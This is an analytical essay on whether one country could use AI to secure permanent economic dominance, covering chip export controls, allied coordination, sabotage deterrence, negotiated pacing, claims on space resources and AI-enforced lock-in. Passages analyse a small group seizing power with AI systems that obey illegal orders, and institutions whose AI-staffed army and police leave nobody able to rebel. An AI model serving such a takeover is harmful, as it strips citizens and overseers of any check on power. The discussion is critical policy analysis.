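The controls have probably deprived China of a lot of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. The scale of smuggling also suggests that Chinese companies could not get the chips they needed at home. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. That is enough power for about a million H100s, or more than half of the computing power that Epoch AI's and Stanford's figures imply for the whole country. The estimates may not count the same chips, but smuggling on this scale would mean that the controls had serious gaps and that China would have had far more chips without the controls.

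The effect on the quality of Chinese models is harder to see. They have stayed about seven months behind American ones on average, despite the much larger gap in computing. That gap still matters for the economic race, because the number of chips determines how many digital workers a country can run. China could have models nearly as good as America's and still get far less work from them in total.

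Critics reply that the controls have given China's chip industry both customers and a reason to hurry. In 2023 Huawei released a phone whose processor came from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC and was more advanced than many American officials had expected. In 2024 the Chinese government set up a chip investment fund of about $47 billion, but it had launched its first such fund a decade earlier, so it wanted to replace foreign chips long before the controls. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment also hold back the manufacturers that are supposed to benefit from the loss of imports. The evidence so far suggests that the controls have slowed China's progress overall, given how few AI chips Huawei can make.

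That balance could change, depending on when full automation arrives. If it arrives within a few years, China's shortage will help the leader when it matters most. But if it takes 15 years, China may have its own complete supply chain by then, and the United States will have lost both the sales and the leverage.

The controls have cost the United States little so far. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled because of the November rule. That is under 2 percent of what American companies are spending on data centres this year, and far less than a ban on selling AI itself would cost.

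### Who could hold to one policy

Even if its output doubled every year, a country would have to keep its lead for roughly five to eight years to outgrow the rest of the world. An American policy to protect that lead would therefore have to survive at least one presidential election, and probably two. The record since January 2025 isn't encouraging, because the government has changed its policy on chips several times in under two years, mostly without a change of president.

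A single government at least has the legal power to forbid sales. But it would need to know what thousands of firms were selling, and to keep voters' support while making them poorer than they would otherwise be. China's government faces less open opposition, but Chinese companies also want foreign customers, and local officials want the revenue.

A bloc of allies starts with more output and more of the supply chain, but any member can undermine it. Between 1949 and 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated limits on exports to communist countries through a committee, CoCom. In the early 1980s the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg secretly sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines, which could make quieter submarine propellers. CoCom still slowed the spread of technology. A leak that narrowed a gap by a few years was tolerable then, but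 it would be far worse in an economy that doubled every year.

Another difficulty is getting partners to agree. Several American partners objected to their place in the AI Diffusion Rule's tiers. More recent cooperation is looser. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) reports that nine governments have agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks from China. A bloc trying to outgrow its rivals would need a common policy on who may buy AI, robots and machine tools, and this agreement falls far short of that.

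The third candidate is a small group that has seized power. It could accept losses that voters would reject, and if its own AI ran the economy, it would have no competing firms to restrain. Binder's argument about political power suggests why such a group might last. Rulers have always needed citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, which gives citizens some power over them. Rulers with oil revenue already depend less on taxpayers and often ignore them, and full automation could put every government in that position.

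The group would first have to take power while it still depended on people. It would need AI systems that obeyed even its illegal orders, and it would need to be the only one with systems that capable. Its members might later turn on one another, like the winners in Davidson's example of a bloc that keeps splitting. Such a group would have the strongest motive of any actor to pursue permanent supremacy, but its coup would also alarm other states the most, because it would leave them in no doubt about what the leader intended.

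### What other states could do

Countries outside the leader's bloc could trade with one another and share knowledge. If together they produced more than half of world output, Davidson's argument would favour them. A smaller counter-bloc could still shorten the lead by pooling chips, engineers and stolen designs, although its members would have to trust each other with technology that each might prefer to keep to itself.

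They could also withhold something the leader needs, and China has already shown that this works. In autumn 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to companies owned by firms on its blacklist, and China announced sweeping controls on rare earths. Both then retreated as part of a trade truce, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended its new rule until 9 November 2026. The United States still depends on China's rare earths. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports that American officials complained in September 2026 that deliveries were falling short, and that the two countries extended the truce by only two months.

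This leverage would weaken with time. Once machines could build mines and refineries with little human labour, the leader might replace a lost supplier within a few years. So followers would have to impose their embargo early, before they could be sure the lead would be permanent.

Sabotage is a more dangerous response. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argue that rivals would try to stop one state from building an AI able to dominate them. They could spy on the project, corrupt its training runs through cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Since every major power is vulnerable to such sabotage, each would be deterred from seeking dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual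 assured destruction.

Critics including Peter Wildeford, Oscar Delaney, and RAND's Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubt that the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds. Nuclear deterrence works because a country can retaliate after an attack. Sabotage has to come before an AI project crosses a certain line, so a rival must know when the project is close, and there is no agreed line. Attackers might not find every data centre, and even a successful attack might delay the project by only a few months. Threatening to bomb a nuclear power could also lead to the war the threat was meant to prevent.

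On the economic route, rivals would get more warning, because a growing industrial base is much easier to observe than a training run. But they would have to destroy thousands of factories and power stations instead of a few data centres, and the leader could rebuild them quickly. For a while, attacks on chip plants might still do lasting damage. Otherwise, a state that wanted to stop the leader would be considering a conventional war that could turn nuclear.

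Advance warning of a lead can be destabilising. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, argues that an overwhelming American lead could look to China "like a closing window" and give it a reason to move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects while it still could. A leader trying to outgrow the world would want its rivals to believe either that they had plenty of time or that it was already too late to act.

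### Negotiated limits

States could instead agree on how fast to develop AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the best-known proposal of 2026, is by the head of Anthropic and sets out three steps: giving independent evaluators employee-like access inside each leading company, coordinating among companies in democracies, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei notes that the second step would need government support because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult.

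Amodei's plan would slow AI without giving up the American lead. He asks Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes the hostile Chinese reaction. Amodei also argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that could include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next. Two 90-day waits would use up nearly all of a seven-month lead unless Chinese companies waited too.

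If both countries waited, the lead would probably still shrink, since followers could keep copying what already exists. Pacing therefore makes permanent supremacy harder to achieve, whatever the plan's supporters intend. People also disagree about who should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting AI companies regulate themselves and points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race.

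Governments' recent agreements on AI do not limit how fast the United States or China may grow. At their September summit in Washington, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping launched a dialogue on AI but left the competition over technology unresolved (ChinaFile, *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit*, 2026). They also agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). About a week later, Trump turned down calls for closer cooperation (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). An American accord with six AI companies covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

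A treaty to make a lead permanent would be hard to keep. Binder points out that even if the United States and China both gave up automated industry, they would have to stop every other country from importing or developing the robots, and any country that defected would be vastly richer within a few years. The closest precedent may be the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which fixed the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3. It worked for over a decade, partly because battleships are easy to count. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave because it no longer accepted a lower limit than the other two.

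### When technology reaches a ceiling

Suppose other states do nothing and the leader reaches 99 percent of world output. Followers would still catch up if technology eventually stopped improving, because even very slow copying would in time give them every technique the leader has.

If machines did all the work and every country used the same techniques, a country's output would depend on its land, minerals and sunlight, which would be the scarce inputs. The United States and China each have about 6 or 7 percent of the world's land. A leader that had reached 99 percent of world output through better technology alone could fall back towards a similar share, or a little more if its land was unusually productive.

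A ceiling might be centuries away, which would make the lead permanent for most practical purposes, but very fast growth would bring the ceiling closer. The leader could also use its temporary wealth to buy land and mines abroad, and Davidson asks whether American companies might eventually own most of the world's physical capital. Foreign governments could refuse to sell, or seize the property later, so the purchases would be safe only while the leader could protect them.

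### Claiming the solar system

Space offers resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so Davidson estimates that capturing all the Sun's energy could raise output a billionfold, if raw materials didn't run short first. A country that captured most of this energy while it was ahead would keep its advantage even after its rivals had learned everything it knew.

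A country could make its lead permanent even if it claimed resources in space only in proportion to its output. If two countries of equal size both double their output every year and one is three years ahead, the leader produces eight times as much as the follower, or 89 percent of their combined output. If both face the same ceiling on Earth, the follower catches up three years after the leader reaches it. But if they divide the solar system in proportion to their output before either reaches that ceiling, the leader keeps 89 percent of it permanently.

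If countries claim resources in proportion to their output, a country with 60 percent of world output would end up with 60 percent of the resources, which preserves a lead but doesn't create one. Davidson leaves open whether early arrivals could do better. They might if each country's space industry starts at a size proportional to its output, doubles at the same rate as the others and takes whatever is free until nothing remains. In this simple model, the leader's final share depends on how many doublings it completes before the others begin.

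| Leader's share of world output | No head start | One doubling | Three doublings | Six doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 40% | 73% | 96% |
| 60% | 60% | 75% | 92% | 99% |

American AI models are currently seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If output doubled every year, a head start of that length would give a country with 25 percent of world output only a third of the resources. It would need a head start of several years to dominate.

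Present-day spaceflight suggests that a country's share of activity in space need not match its share of world output. The American company SpaceX alone launched more than 80 percent of the mass that reached orbit in 2024, while the United States produced about a quarter of world output. The first country to arrive might also have a physical advantage, since solar collectors close to the Sun shade those further out. But the first industry in space would be small, fragile and within range of other countries' missiles, and rivals that expected to lose everything would have good reason to attack it. Davidson suggests that the leader might win their consent with a credible promise to respect their sovereignty, but it would have to keep that promise after they had lost the power to enforce it.

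International law seems to rule all this out. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United States, China and Russia have all joined, says that outer space is "not subject to national appropriation", whether by claim of sovereignty, occupation or use. A state cannot avoid the treaty by sending a private company, because Article VI makes states responsible for what their companies do in space.

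But Article I of the Outer Space Treaty leaves every state free to use space, and states disagree about which uses count as appropriation. A 2015 American law lets companies own what they extract from an asteroid, though not the asteroid itself. The Artemis Accords, an American-led set of principles signed by dozens of countries but not China or Russia, also treat extraction as compatible with the treaty. On that reading, a leader could dismantle an asteroid to build solar collectors without claiming territory. Satellite orbits offer a precedent. Nobody owns them, but the International Telecommunication Union has mostly given rights to orbital positions and radio frequencies to whoever applied first.

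The treaty also has no court or police force of its own, and Article XVI lets a state withdraw with one year's notice. If output doubled every year, the notice period would delay the leader by only one doubling. The ban would still matter, because a formal claim to the solar system would openly breach it and could unite other countries early. It would do much less against a leader that quietly occupied the best places.

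### Institutions that don't wear out

Even a country that owned most of the solar system could lose its position through revolution or civil war, or because its leaders came to want something else. Past empires had no way to prevent this. Rulers died, their successors had different aims, and officials reinterpreted the founding documents.

In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could remove these causes of change. An institution could store copies of a detailed record of its goals, including AI systems that understood them, in many places. If one copy became corrupted, the institution could correct it to match the majority. If each of 11 copies had an independent 1 percent chance of error in a given passage between checks, the chance of six or more being wrong at once would be about one in two billion.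 When an unforeseen question came up, the institution could restart an original AI system and ask what its founders would have wanted. AI systems loyal to the same goals would also staff the army and the police, leaving nobody to rebel. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could last for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

The argument depends on making AI reliably pursue the goals its developers give it, which they can't yet do. Copying protects a goal from random damage, but 11 identical systems with the same hidden flaw would all vote the same way. The institution would also need enough power to defeat every outside threat. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume it would have that power because most of the world's economic and military powers had agreed to set it up. Their argument explains how a dominant power could stay dominant, but gives no reason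 to think that one country would become dominant.

The same methods could protect other arrangements just as well. For example, several countries could use AI they all trusted to enforce a treaty dividing the solar system among them, and none could then outgrow the rest.
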